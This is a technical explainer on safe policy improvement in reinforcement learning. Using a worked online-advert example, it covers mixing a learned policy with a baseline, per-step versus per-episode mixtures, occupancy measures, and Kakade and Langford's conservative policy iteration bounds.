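# Safe policy improvement by mixing a learned policy with a baseline policy

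## Why can a learned policy do worse than the one it replaces?

Safe policy improvement is a problem in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with making a series of decisions to gain a long-run reward. Someone has a decision rule that works tolerably well and records of what happened under it. From those records, a computer can work out a new rule that looks better. The problem is how to benefit from the new rule without much risk that it turns out worse than the old one. One of the simplest remedies is to mix the two, following the new rule some of the time and the old one the rest.

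The situation is common. *Robust Policy Optimization with Baseline Guarantees* (Chow, Petrik and Ghavamzadeh, 2018) mentions online marketing, inventory control, health informatics and finance. It also says that a manager with a working strategy usually won't run an untested one without some assurance that it will do at least as well.

### A shop, its adverts and its log

Suppose an online shop shows each visitor one advert per weekly visit. The shop is invented to keep the arithmetic simple, but *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) tested its method on a similar problem, using real data from a Fortune 20 company.

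The standard description of such a problem is a Markov decision process. It consists of states (what the shop knows about the visitor when it chooses), actions (the adverts), a reward for each action in each state, and transition probabilities P(s′|s,a), the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′ next. "Markov" means that these chances depend only on the present state and action, not on earlier ones. A policy, written π, is a decision rule that assigns a probability to each action in every state.

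The policy already in use is the baseline policy, π_b. In the shop's case it shows everybody a plain banner, for which an advertiser pays $4 a time. Two visitors in three come back the following week, and the third never returns. Later money counts for less than money now, so a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks the reward again with every week that passes. Let γ be 0.9. The return of a policy is the expected discounted sum of its rewards:

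J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

The value of a state, V(s), is the same sum counted from that state onwards. A visitor who has just arrived is worth $4 now, plus 0.9 × 2/3 = 0.6 times the value of a visitor next week. So V = 4 + 0.6V, which gives V = $10. Every visitor starts in the same state here, so J(π_b) is also $10.

A second advertiser offers $6 for a pop-up. Visitors hate it, and only one in three comes back. If the shop shows the pop-up once and then returns to the banner, it can expect 6 + 0.9 × 1/3 × 10 = $9. That is $1 less than if it had kept the banner, so the pop-up has an advantage of −1. The advantage of an action is how much higher the expected return is from taking that action once and then following the baseline than from following the baseline from the start. The policy advantage, 𝔸, of a new policy is the average advantage of its actions over the states that the baseline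 visits, with earlier visits weighted more because of the discount. Always showing the pop-up is even worse than showing it once, with an expected return of 6/(1 − 0.3), or about $8.57.

The shop doesn't know any of this about the pop-up. Its log holds thousands of banners but only three pop-ups, and the visitor happened to come back after two of those three. A learned model is an estimate of the transition probabilities, and the simplest way to get one is to calculate the share of times in the log that action a in state s was followed by s′. This gives the pop-up a return rate of two in three, the same as the banner's. In this model, a policy of always showing the pop-up earns 6/(1 − 0.6) = $15 per visitor. That policy is the candidate policy, π_c. The shop adopts it expecting earnings per visitor to rise from $10 to $15, but they fall to $8.57.

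Model error, e(s,a), puts a number on how far off the counts may be. It is a bound on the L1 distance between the true next-state probabilities P and the learned ones P̂, that is, on the sum of the absolute differences:

Σ_s′ |P(s′|s,a) − P̂(s′|s,a)| ≤ e(s,a)

The distance runs from 0 (a perfect model) to 2 (the model gives zero probability to every outcome that can actually happen). For the pop-up it is 1/3 + 1/3 = 2/3, and for the banner, with thousands of observations, it is close to zero. The shop can't compute the pop-up's distance because it doesn't know P. It can only infer a bound from the number of observations, and with three observations the bound is very loose.

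### Why optimising finds the errors

The more rarely tried options an optimiser searches, the more likely it is to find a bad one that looks good by chance. If the pop-up's true return rate is one in three, at least two of three visitors will return about 26% of the time, so the shop may simply have been unlucky. But if the log contains ten adverts as bad as the pop-up, each shown three times, the chance that at least one looks this good is 95%, and the optimiser will choose one that does.

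*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) studies the general effect in business decisions. In one of its examples, reprinted in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019), three options are all worth zero, and each has an unbiased estimate with a standard deviation of one. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, and with ten options it averages 1.54. This upward bias comes entirely from picking the largest estimate.

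Call the option with the highest estimate the pick, and the option with the highest true value the best option. The pick's estimate is at least as high as the best option's estimate, and its true value is no higher than the best option's true value. The pick's estimate minus its true value is therefore at least as large as the same difference for the best option. Because the estimates are unbiased, the best option's difference averages zero, so the pick's estimate is on average at least as high as its true value.

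Earning less than predicted doesn't necessarily mean earning less than the baseline. If the shop had equally good data on every advert, choosing the one with the highest estimate could still be sensible, even if it earned less than the shop had hoped. But the baseline produced the data, so the model's estimates are accurate for the baseline's own actions and poor for most others. When a reliable estimate of $10 is compared with many noisy ones, one of the noisy estimates is likely to be the highest, even if that advert actually earns less than $10.

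An experiment by Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, supports this. They used a five-by-five grid in which an agent tries to reach the opposite corner but moves in its chosen direction only 75% of the time. The baseline scored 0.4 and the best possible policy 0.6. They repeatedly generated a random log from the baseline, computed the optimal policy for the model estimated from its counts, and measured that policy in the true grid. The learned policy beat the baseline on average but was fairly often catastrophic, sometimes even with very large logs, because the baseline took some actions so rarely that a large log still held only one or two examples of them. When they filled the logs with random moves instead and changed nothing else, the same method became safe with 100 or more recorded runs, judged by the average of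 its worst 1% of results. This is good evidence that uneven coverage caused the failures.

The risk also depends on how good the baseline is. On random problems with 50 states, Laroche and colleagues found that plain optimisation safely improved on the baseline when the baseline was only slightly better than acting at random. When the baseline was close to optimal, the worst runs fell below it, because a better baseline leaves more room to do worse.

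Avoiding a model does not help either. In a simulated helicopter task, the same researchers trained a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the long-run value of each action directly from the log. With logs of 10,000 to 30,000 steps, it did significantly worse than the baseline on average, and the worst tenth of its runs got the lowest possible score.

When a policy is learned using a model, researchers call this problem model exploitation. *RENEW* (2026), a paper on repairing learned models, describes it as a policy reaching transitions that the model misestimates and collecting high returns there that don't carry over to the real environment. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a stricter definition, under which a model is exploitable if some policy has a higher return than another in the model but a lower return in reality. The banner and the pop-up are such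 a pair. The paper proves that if action probabilities can vary freely, even within a small range, any model that doesn't rank all policies in the order of their real returns must strictly reverse the order of some pair, leaving aside the trivial case where all policies come out equal. This remains true among nearly optimal policies.

The reversed pair may do little harm, because the two policies may differ only slightly in value and the optimiser may never come near them. A more useful result limits how large a reversal can be. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let d be half the largest L1 error anywhere in the model. If one policy beats another by more than d/(1 − γ)² in the model, it can't be worse by more than that amount in reality. This limit is 100d at γ = 0.9 and 10,000d at γ = 0.99. Returns can't exceed 10 in the first case and 100 in the second, so this simple form of the bound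 rules nothing out unless d is below 0.1 or 0.01 respectively. A model can therefore be quite accurate one step ahead and still be a poor guide to which policy is better over a long horizon.

### What "safe" promises

A method for safe policy improvement takes the log and the baseline and returns a policy π such that

Pr( J(π) ≥ J(π_b) − ζ ) ≥ 1 − δ

Here ζ is the tolerance, the largest loss relative to the baseline that the user will accept, and 1 − δ is the confidence level. The probability is over the logs that could have been collected. If the visitors had behaved a little differently, the method would have received a different log and might have returned another policy. With δ = 0.05, at most one log in twenty may lead to a policy that falls short of the baseline by more than ζ.

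Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, use this definition and point out that ζ allows some loss, so despite the name, the policy need not improve on the baseline. If the shop sets ζ at 50 cents, a policy worth $9.50 passes. Chow and colleagues instead take ζ = 0 and assume that the bound on model error holds for certain, which removes δ too. Thomas and colleagues let the user set a minimum return directly. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) has the strictest wording, that one should adopt a new policy only with a high-probability certificate that it outperforms the baseline.

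A method can satisfy the formula trivially by returning π_b every time, so the guarantee doesn't show that the method is useful. That also depends on how often it finds a real improvement, so *Policy Learning with Abstention* reports how often each method returns a policy worse than the baseline and how often it returns a strictly better one.

In principle, more data would also solve the problem. Laroche and colleagues state how many observations per state and action are enough to make the model's optimal policy safe. For a grid like theirs, with 25 states, four actions and γ = 0.95, a tolerance of 0.1 and 95% confidence, the formula gives about eight million observations of every action in every state. This is why there is interest in methods that need less data.

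In safe policy improvement, "safe" refers only to expected return. Laroche and colleagues call the word overloaded in reinforcement learning, where it can also refer to whether people can interrupt a system or to exploration in hazardous surroundings. A policy can raise the average return and still treat some visitors very badly, and any harm that the reward leaves out doesn't count. The new policy is also compared only with the baseline, so if a hospital's present dosing rule injures patients, a new rule that injures just as many can pass. Galesloot and colleagues say plainly that the guarantee assumes the baseline is safe and doesn't itself limit how dangerous the new policy may be. To set such a limit, they add a "shield", which rules out actions with too high a chance of leading to states that the user has marked as unsafe.

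Thomas and colleagues also caution that calling a policy safe is a statement about one's belief given the data, not about the policy itself. The pop-up policy is worth $8.57 whatever data the log contains. A different log would change only what the shop has reason to believe about it. Their guarantee assumes that future visitors behave like past ones.

### Following the candidate part of the time

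Suppose the shop hedges. On every visit it shows the pop-up with probability α and the banner otherwise. For any baseline and candidate, the mixed policy is

π_α(a|s) = (1 − α) π_b(a|s) + α π_c(a|s)

so that α = 0 is the pure baseline and α = 1 the pure candidate. With α = 0.1 the shop's true return is about $9.77. It loses 23 cents per visitor, where full adoption would have cost it $1.43. The price of this protection shows up if the model was right all along: the shop then earns $10.50 when it could have had $15. And 23 cents is still a loss. A small α limits the harm a bad candidate can do, but it can't turn a bad candidate into a good one.

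The formula goes back to *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (Kakade and Langford, 2002), where it is the update step of conservative policy iteration. The algorithm mixes the two policies because replacing a policy outright is sure to help only if the new one chooses a better action in every state. Thomas and colleagues used the same mixture to keep a search through policies from overfitting a small log, and chose α by cross-validation. The model-based line of work, which starts from a learned model and a bound on its error, comes from Chow and colleagues and from *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret* (Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh, 2016). Petrik and colleagues combine the two policies state by state, using the learned policy where the model is accurate or the gain is large and the baseline everywhere else.

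## What does it mean to mix two policies?

When the shop hedged, it chose at random between the pop-up and the banner on every visit. It could instead choose at random once for each new visitor and then show that person the same advert every week. Either way, it follows the candidate policy with probability α, but the two schemes earn different amounts and expose visitors to the pop-up differently.

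### One draw per step or one per episode

The formula for π_α in the previous section describes a per-step mixture, in which a new draw at every step picks the action from π_c with probability α and from π_b otherwise. This is an ordinary Markov policy because the chance of each action depends only on the present state. In a per-episode mixture, a single draw at the start of an episode decides which policy to follow until the episode ends. An episode is one run of the process from start to finish, which for the shop means all the visits of one visitor. A per-episode mixture is easy to run, as *Absorbing Markov Decision Processes* (2025) points out, because it adds only one random choice. But the mixture as a whole is not Markov, because the shop has to remember its draw. A visitor who saw the pop-up last week is certain to see it again.

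*Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2023) defines both forms and builds a learning algorithm on each, StepMix and EpsMix. Other papers use "mixture" for one or the other. In *Optimizing over a Restricted Policy Class in MDPs* (Banijamali, Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues, 2019), it means a draw at every step. *Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety* (Ni and Kamgarpour, 2026) uses a formula that looks just like the one for π_α but draws once, at the start, so a reader can't tell from the formula alone which kind a paper uses. It also calls the result Markovian, which is true of whichever policy the draw selects but not of the mixture. Action averaging differs from both because it executes a weighted average of two numerical actions, which may be an action that neither policy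 would take.

The return of a per-episode mixture takes one line to derive. A share 1 − α of episodes follow the baseline throughout and earn J(π_b) on average, and the remaining share α earn J(π_c), so

J_episode(α) = (1 − α) J(π_b) + α J(π_c)

J_episode(α) − J(π_b) = α [J(π_c) − J(π_b)]

A weight of α = 0.1 on the candidate gives a tenth of its gain or loss relative to the baseline. Changing α among positive values changes the size of that difference but not whether it is a gain or a loss. An intermediate weight therefore only makes sense as a hedge when the returns are uncertain, since someone who knew both returns would choose 0 or 1.

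In the shop, always showing the pop-up loses $1.43 per visitor, so showing it to a tenth of visitors loses 14 cents per visitor on average. If the tolerance is 50 cents, α can go up to 0.35. The per-step mixture with α = 0.1 lost 23 cents. Its return is

J_step(α) = (4 + 2α) / (0.4 + 0.3α)

because a visit brings in 4 + 2α dollars on average, and the discounted chance of another visit is 0.6 − 0.3α. The loss is larger because of who sees the pop-ups. When the shop draws once per visitor, the people who get pop-ups soon leave, and it has few chances to show them more. When it draws on every visit, the banners keep bringing people back, and one visit in ten is still a pop-up. If the pop-up had the return rate that the shop's faulty model gave it, the same as the banner's, both mixtures would earn $10.50. The two can differ only when the choice of action affects which states come later.

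### Equally good policies can make a bad mixture

As α rises, the shop's per-step return at least falls steadily from $10 to $8.57. Other tasks are less orderly. Take one with two steps and no discounting, in which the baseline always plays action a and the candidate always plays b. The reward comes at the end and is 1 if the two actions match and 0 otherwise. (The state at the second step records the first action, so this is a proper Markov decision process.) Both pure policies earn 1, and so does every per-episode mixture of them. The per-step mixture matches only if both draws come out the same way:

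J_step(α) = (1 − α)² + α²

The probability that two independent draws pick the same policy is α² + (1 − α)², which is 0.82 at α = 0.1 and 0.5 at α = 0.5. Switching policies partway through a task can fail even when each policy works alone. For example, a driver can pass an obstacle on either side, but not by changing sides halfway.

Now suppose the reward is 1 if the two actions differ and 0 if they match. Both pure policies get 0, while the per-step mixture gets 2α(1 − α) on average, which peaks at 0.5 when α = 0.5.

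These numbers are easier to understand if all the draws are made in advance. The per-step mixture is then a single draw among four plans: aa with probability (1 − α)², ab and ba with probability α(1 − α) each, and bb with probability α². Neither policy would carry out ab or ba, and the returns of aa and bb give no information about how good those two plans are. *Model-Free, Regret-Optimal Best Policy Identification in Online CMDPs* (2023) uses the same method to prove that, for any Markov policy, there is a once-per-episode draw among deterministic policies that visits every state and takes every action as often as the Markov policy does.

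With a per-step mixture, whether the return rises or falls relative to the baseline can depend on α, the weight on the candidate. Suppose that aa earns 1, bb earns 1.2 and mixed pairs earn nothing. The candidate is 20% better than the baseline, but the mixture is worse than the baseline at every positive α below about 0.91. The opposite case is more dangerous. If aa earns 0.5, mixed pairs earn 1 and bb earns nothing, the mixture beats the baseline at every positive α below two thirds, but adopting the candidate fully reduces the return to zero.

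*The Value Function Polytope in Reinforcement Learning* (Dadashi, Ali Taïga and colleagues, 2019) shows when this can happen. Between two arbitrary policies, the values along a per-step mixture may change neither linearly nor monotonically. If the policies differ in only one state, increasing the weight moves all the values in the same direction, though not at a constant rate. In the paper's example, one action stays in the same state with no reward, and the other ends the episode with a reward of 1. If the baseline always stays and the candidate always leaves, the mixture is worth α/(1 − γ(1 − α)). At γ = 0.9, a weight of 0.1 already gives 0.53, more than half of the candidate's value. The shop also has only one state in which it makes a choice, so its return keeps falling as the weight rises.

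A mixture can also beat both of its component policies in less artificial problems. *Actor-Critic based Improper Reinforcement Learning* (Zaki, Mohan and colleagues, 2022) describes a server with two queues that can handle one packet per time slot, while each queue receives 0.49 packets per slot on average. Each of two policies nearly always serves a different queue, so the neglected queue grows without limit. An even per-step mixture serves each queue half the time, which is just enough to keep up. An even per-episode mixture would fail whichever policy it drew. The researchers also balanced a simulated pole on a cart by mixing two controllers that both failed on their own. They had made these by adding a random error to the optimal controller and subtracting the same error from it. This setup favoured mixing, since a learned candidate's errors have no particular reason to cancel out the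 baseline's.

### How often each policy visits each state

The two kinds of mixture are easier to compare using the occupancy of a policy. This is the expected number of times that each action occurs in each state, with later occurrences discounted:

μ_π(s,a) = Σ_t γᵗ Pr(s_t = s, a_t = a)

Summing over the actions gives the occupancy of the state, μ_π(s). Some authors multiply everything by 1 − γ so that the total is 1. A visitor who always sees the banner makes 1 + 0.6 + 0.36 + … = 2.5 discounted visits, and one who always sees the pop-up makes 1/(1 − 0.3) = 1.43. Multiplying by $4 and $6 gives the familiar $10 and $8.57. In general,

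J(π) = Σ_{s,a} μ_π(s,a) r(s,a)

where r(s,a) is the expected reward, so two policies with the same occupancy have the same return.

The occupancy of a per-episode mixture is the weighted average of the two policies' occupancies, (1 − α)μ_b + αμ_c, as *Active Exploration via Experiment Design in Markov Chains* (2022) notes. There is also a single Markov policy with exactly this occupancy. To find it, divide the mixture's occupancy of each state and action by its occupancy of the state. Zahavy, Cohen and colleagues (2019), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Frank-Wolfe*, give the formula for any number of policies and credit it to Syed, Bowling and Schapire (2008). For two policies it becomes

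π̃(a|s) = (1 − w(s)) π_b(a|s) + w(s) π_c(a|s)

w(s) = α μ_c(s) / [(1 − α) μ_b(s) + α μ_c(s)]

A per-episode mixture has the same return as a per-step mixture whose weight varies from state to state. The weight w(s) is the discounted share of visits to s that come from episodes that run the candidate. It is 0 in states that only the baseline reaches, 1 in states that only the candidate reaches, and α in states that both visit equally often. In the matching task with α = 0.5, w is 0.5 at the start, 0 after an a and 1 after a b. The equivalent Markov policy therefore picks its first action at random and then repeats it, so it always earns 1. In the shop with α = 0.1, w is 0.143/(2.25 + 0.143), or about 0.06. Showing the pop-up with an independent 6% probability on each visit earns the same $9.86 as showing it every week to 10% of visitors.

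The proof that π̃ has the right occupancy rests on a balance equation. The occupancy of a state equals the chance of starting there plus the discounted flow into it from all other states and actions:

μ(s′) = p₀(s′) + γ Σ_{s,a} μ(s,a) P(s′|s,a)

The mixture's occupancy satisfies this equation because both of its components do. By the definition of π̃, μ(s,a) equals μ(s)π̃(a|s), and substituting this gives the balance equation for π̃. With γ below 1, that equation has only one solution, so the mixture and π̃ have the same occupancy. Laroche, Tachet des Combes and Buckman (2022), in *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures*, prove this for policies with any kind of memory within an episode and extend it to infinite state spaces. They thought nobody had formally proved the basic result before, but *Constrained discounted Markov decision processes with Borel state spaces* (2018) traces it to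 work by Borkar in 1988.

Policies with equal occupancy can still produce quite different episodes. In an example from the 2022 paper by Laroche and colleagues, every episode under one policy has the same length, while episode lengths under its Markov equivalent vary at random. In the shop, a tenth of visitors see only pop-ups under the per-episode mixture, while under the equivalent Markov policy every visitor has a small chance of seeing one at each visit. The average earnings are equal, but quantities that aren't expected sums of rewards, such as the worst experience a visitor can have, may differ.

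### Choosing the best weights

Given several candidate policies, one might look for the mixture with the highest return. For per-episode mixtures this is trivial once the returns are known, because the best mixture puts all its weight on the best policy. For per-step mixtures, Banijamali and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard even when the transition probabilities are known, so no polynomial-time algorithm can solve it unless P = NP. Finding the best of all possible policies takes only polynomial time, because there is always an optimal policy that never randomises, but a restricted set of mixtures may contain no such policy.

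Their proof extends the two-step task to a network of m points, each with its own policy. At the first step, policy i moves to point i. At the second step, the mixture draws a policy j, and there is a penalty if j is the same point as i or a neighbour of it. To keep the chance of a penalty low, the mixture must spread its weight over points that are not neighbours. If the largest set of such points has k members, the lowest achievable chance of a penalty is 1/k. Finding the best weights would therefore give k, and computing k is a classic NP-hard problem. An earlier version, *Optimizing over a Restricted Policy Class in Markov Decision Processes* (Banijamali, Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues, 2018), adds that even approximating the best mixture to arbitrary accuracy is NP-hard, but the published version omits this remark.

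Two methods partly get around this. Banijamali and colleagues give an efficient method that comes close to the best mixture when the policies' occupancies overlap heavily, and it only needs to run the original policies. Zaki and colleagues adjust the weights by following the gradient of the return. Their convergence result assumes that the weights of the useful policies stay away from zero, which they saw in simulations but did not prove.

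The difficulty comes from the number of policies. With one baseline and one candidate, α is the only number to choose, and a computer can calculate the return in a model for a hundred values of α. The remaining difficulty is that the model may be wrong.

### Who is exposed to the candidate

Even a very small per-step weight reaches almost every long episode. The chance that an episode of T steps contains at least one candidate action is

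1 − (1 − α)ᵀ

If α = 0.01 and every episode lasts T = 500 steps, a per-step mixture takes at least one candidate action in 99.3% of episodes. A per-episode mixture with the same α runs the baseline alone in 99% of episodes and the candidate for all 500 steps in the other 1%. Both mixtures average five candidate actions per episode. A per-step mixture would need an α of about 1 in 50,000 to run the baseline alone in 99% of episodes.

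Which of these is safer depends on how harm happens. The table shows the share of episodes in which harm occurs when α = 0.01 and T = 500, assuming baseline actions never cause harm.

| What causes the harm | Per-step mixture | Per-episode mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Any single candidate action | 99.3% | 1% |
| Each candidate action, with a 10% chance | 39% | 1% |
| Ten candidate actions in a row | practically 0% | 1% |

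Drawing a policy at every step is much worse than drawing one per episode if a single wrong dose can kill a patient, although it is much better if patients recover from one wrong dose but not from a week of them. The per-episode mixture also concentrates the risk on a few people. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the policy drawn for a given episode may fall below the required return, and that the guarantee holds only on average over the draw. Such a guarantee may be acceptable for adverts, but it doesn't protect a patient who is assigned a bad policy.

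Concentrated exposure makes it easier to learn about the candidate. The exposed episodes follow π_c from start to finish, so their average return is an unbiased estimate of J(π_c), and the straight-line formula gives the return at every other weight. A per-step trial at a small α estimates the return only at that α. In the task where mixed pairs earned the most, such a trial would have supported adopting a candidate whose own return is zero.

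## How much can a small step towards the candidate gain or lose?

A per-step mixture can beat the baseline at a small α and do far worse than it at a large one. Kakade and Langford proved a lower bound on the mixture's return that holds at every α. The bound uses the policy advantage 𝔸 and the size of the candidate's largest expected advantage or disadvantage in any single state. Estimating these from data is a separate problem, so we assume for now that both are known exactly.

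### The performance difference lemma

The proof starts by comparing two policies one step at a time. Suppose someone follows a new policy π and asks after every step whether that one action left them better or worse off than the baseline's choice would have. On average, the answer is the advantage of the action. Adding up these gains and losses, with the usual discount, gives the whole difference between the two returns:

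J(π) − J(π_b) = Σ_t γᵗ E[A_b(s_t, a_t)]

Here A_b(s,a) is the advantage of action a in state s relative to the baseline, and the states and actions are those that occur under π. This equation, the performance difference lemma, holds exactly for any two policies.

To prove it, let V_b(s) be the value of state s under the baseline, and take any episode with rewards r_t. Then

Σ_t γᵗ r_t = V_b(s₀) + Σ_t γᵗ [r_t + γV_b(s_{t+1}) − V_b(s_t)]

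because every V_b on the right appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they all cancel. The average of V_b(s₀) is J(π_b). For a given state and action, the average of the bracket is the value of taking that action once and then following the baseline, minus the value of following the baseline throughout. That is the advantage.

In the shop, the pop-up has an advantage of −$1 on every visit. Always showing it produces 1.43 discounted visits, so it loses $1.43. The mixture with α = 0.1 produces 2.33 discounted visits and shows the pop-up on a tenth of them, so it loses 23 cents. Both losses match the earlier figures.

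The lemma depends on the states the new policy visits, which can't be observed until it runs. The policy advantage instead uses the baseline's states, which the log covers. For the shop, using the baseline's 2.5 visits predicts a loss of 25 cents instead of 23. The theorem bounds the error from this substitution.

### Deriving the bound

Let g(s) be the candidate's expected advantage in state s, that is, the average of A_b(s,a) over the candidate's actions, and let ε be the largest absolute value of g in any state. The baseline's own expected advantage is zero everywhere, because V_b(s) is already the average over the baseline's actions. The mixture picks the candidate with probability α, so its expected advantage in s is αg(s), and the lemma becomes

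J(π_α) − J(π_b) = α Σ_t γᵗ E_α[g(s_t)]

where E_α averages over the states that the mixture visits.

By step t the mixture has made t earlier draws. With probability (1 − α)ᵗ they all picked the baseline, and then the state s_t has exactly the distribution it would have under the baseline. Let ρ_t = 1 − (1 − α)ᵗ be the probability that at least one draw picked the candidate. In that case the system could be anywhere, but g is still at least −ε. So, writing E_b for the average over the baseline's states,

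E_α[g(s_t)] ≥ (1 − ρ_t) E_b[g(s_t)] − ρ_t ε ≥ E_b[g(s_t)] − 2ρ_t ε

The second inequality holds because E_b[g(s_t)] is at most ε. Now sum over time. The discounted sum of E_b[g(s_t)] is 𝔸/(1 − γ), and the discounted sum of ρ_t is

1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − α)) = αγ / [(1 − γ)(1 − γ(1 − α))]

Putting these together gives the theorem:

J(π_α) − J(π_b) ≥ (α/(1 − γ)) · (𝔸 − 2αγε/(1 − γ(1 − α)))

For small α, the gain is proportional to α and the penalty to α², because harm that 𝔸 doesn't already count requires two candidate actions, one to move the system somewhere new and another to do badly there. If 𝔸 is positive, the mixture therefore improves on the baseline for every positive α ≤ 1 that is below (1 − γ)𝔸/[γ(2ε − 𝔸)]. *Conservative Policy Iteration For Zero-Sum POSGs* (2026) extends the idea to two-player games in which neither side sees the full state. In these games, small enough steps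 still strictly improve a player's "pessimistic value", unless the policy is already locally optimal.

If 𝔸 is negative, a small step towards the candidate makes the policy worse, even when the candidate is better overall. In the two-step task, the candidate earned 1.2 and the baseline 1, but mixed pairs earned nothing, so replacing one of the baseline's actions with b reduced the reward from 1 to 0. The same problem can arise when a candidate comes from planning several steps ahead. *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration Beyond the Tabular Case* (Eshwar, Thoppe and colleagues, 2025) cites a result by Efroni and others that conservative updates are then not guaranteed to improve the policy at every step.

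### A good first step towards a terrible policy

Kakade and Langford mention that a two-state example attains their bound at every α, but they don't give the example. The following one attains it. A machine can run gently or hard. The baseline always runs it gently and earns $1 a step. The first hard run earns $2 but wears the machine out. After that, a hard run earns nothing, while a gentle run still earns $1. With γ = 0.9, the baseline's return is $10.

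Running hard has an advantage of +$1 on a new machine and −$1 on a worn one. Under the baseline the machine never wears out, so 𝔸 = 1, and ε is also 1. The candidate looks good in every state the baseline visits, but following it alone earns $2 once and then nothing, which is $8 less than the baseline earns.

The mixture's return rises to $10.19 at α = 0.046, then falls, passing $10 at α = 0.11 and reaching $2 at α = 1. The theorem gives exactly these figures, so nobody could improve the bound without using more information about the problem. At α = 1, the bound on the change in return reduces to (𝔸 − 2γε)/(1 − γ), which here is (1 − 1.8)/0.1 = −8.

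The baseline's log contains neither a hard run nor a worn machine, so it can't be used to estimate 𝔸 or ε. To estimate 𝔸, Kakade and Langford run the baseline, try one random action and then return to the baseline. On the machine, this would show that a single hard run gains $1. It would never show the effect of a second hard run, which is needed to put an upper limit on ε.

### How small the steps have to be

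Without knowing ε, one can still use the largest possible reward. Kakade and Langford let rewards lie between 0 and R and multiply all returns and advantages by 1 − γ. A return is then a weighted average reward per step, also between 0 and R, and ε can't exceed R. The theorem keeps the same form in these units. Replacing ε by R and simplifying the penalty gives a weaker bound that is easy to maximise:

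J(π_α) − J(π_b) ≥ (α/(1 − γ)) · (𝔸 − 2αR/(1 − γ))

The best choice is α = (1 − γ)𝔸/(4R), which guarantees a gain of at least 𝔸²/(8R).

Take γ = 0.9, R = 1 and 𝔸 = 0.1. In ordinary units, this candidate's actions are worth 1 more than the baseline's on average, on a scale where returns run from 0 to 10, so it is a promising candidate. The formula gives

α = 0.1 × 0.1/4 = 0.0025

gain ≥ 0.1²/8 = 0.00125

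Only one action in 400 comes from the candidate, and the guaranteed gain is about a thousandth of the possible range. At α = 1 and ε = 1, the original bound limits the fall in return to 17, which is uninformative because returns lie between 0 and 1.

Such small steps make improvement slow. At the guaranteed rate, raising the return by 0.1 takes 80 updates if 𝔸 does not fall. Moving half of the weight off the original baseline takes 277 updates of this size. Checking a single update by experiment is also hardly feasible. If returns vary between episodes with a standard deviation of 0.25, the gain equals two standard errors only after 320,000 episodes under each policy.

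The actual gains may be much larger than these guaranteed ones, because the formula must hold even if one candidate action leads to states where the candidate performs as badly as the reward scale permits.

### Conservative policy iteration

Kakade and Langford turned this step into an algorithm, conservative policy iteration, by repeating it. After each update, the mixture takes over as the baseline for the next one. The algorithm needs a routine that proposes candidates whose policy advantage is within some margin κ of the highest possible. A regression fitted to the advantages can do this if its error, averaged over the visited states, is at most κ/2. Each round then goes as follows:

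1. Ask the routine for a candidate.
2. Run the current policy many times, trying one random action in each run, to estimate the candidate's policy advantage to within κ/3.
3. If the estimate is below 2κ/3, stop and keep the current policy.
4. Otherwise subtract κ/3 from the estimate to allow for error, compute α from the formula above, mix, and start again.

The loop ends after at most 72R²/κ² rounds, because every update raises the return by at least κ²/(72R) and the return can't exceed R. When the loop stops, no policy has a policy advantage of 2κ or more over the current one. These guarantees all hold together with probability at least 1 − δ.

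With R = 1 and κ = 0.1, the limit is 7,200 rounds. If there are two actions and δ = 0.05, the inequality that Kakade and Langford use for step 2 requires about 360,000 runs per round, or 2.6 billion in total if all 7,200 rounds are needed. Thomas and colleagues tried the algorithm on a small grid and found that even one change to the policy required more runs than their plots covered. They add that the analysis was meant to show how the method scales to larger problems, not to provide a practical guarantee of safety. *On the Performance Bounds of some Policy Search Dynamic Programming Algorithms* (2013) explains that the algorithm must also store every candidate so far, because the current policy is a mixture of them all.

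Stopping doesn't mean that the policy is nearly optimal. A policy may have no good alternatives in the states it visits and still be far from the best, because the best policy goes elsewhere. One of Kakade and Langford's examples is a chain of 50 states in which two of the three actions lead away from the goal. An agent that acts at random needs about 10¹⁵ steps to get there, so until then every estimated advantage is zero. They therefore assume a restart distribution, which means that the algorithm can begin its runs in states spread widely over the problem. The final policy's shortfall from the optimum is then at most

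(2κ/(1 − γ)) · max_s d*(s)/d(s)

where d*(s) and d(s) are the shares of discounted time that the optimal policy and the final policy spend in state s. The optimal policy starts from the real starting states and the final policy from the restarts. Even if the two shares were equal everywhere, getting within 0.1 of the optimum at γ = 0.9 would need κ = 0.005, and the limit on rounds would rise to 2.9 million.

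Restarts are easy in a simulator, but a hospital can't choose which states its patients start in. With restarts, every update is guaranteed to raise the return measured from the restart states, but Kakade and Langford acknowledge that the return from the real starting states may not rise. Someone who needs every update to beat the current baseline in actual use has to start the runs where real episodes start, and accept that the search may stop early.

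### Sharper bounds

Much of the estimated loss comes from a worst-case assumption about how much the candidate differs from the baseline. Pirotta, Restelli and colleagues (2013) reduced this estimate in *Safe Policy Iteration*, and Metelli, Pirotta and colleagues (2021) went further in a longer paper with the same main title. Their bound uses the actual difference between the two policies.

The argument is short. A mixture with weight α changes the action probabilities in any state by at most 2α in total. As the lecture slides *Conservative Policy Iteration* show, its discounted distribution over states can then differ from the baseline's by at most 2γα/(1 − γ), in L1 distance. If the candidate often agrees with the baseline, the shift is smaller. Let D be the L1 distance between the two policies' action probabilities, averaged over the states that the baseline visits, which lies between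 0 and 2. Let S be the span of g, its highest value minus its lowest. In ordinary units,

J(π_α) − J(π_b) ≥ α𝔸/(1 − γ) − α²γDS/[2(1 − γ)²]

The span appears because moving time between two states does no harm if the candidate's advantage is the same in both. Pirotta and colleagues had used the largest distance between the policies in any state, which Metelli and colleagues replaced with the average. The best weight is now

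α = (1 − γ)𝔸/(γDS)

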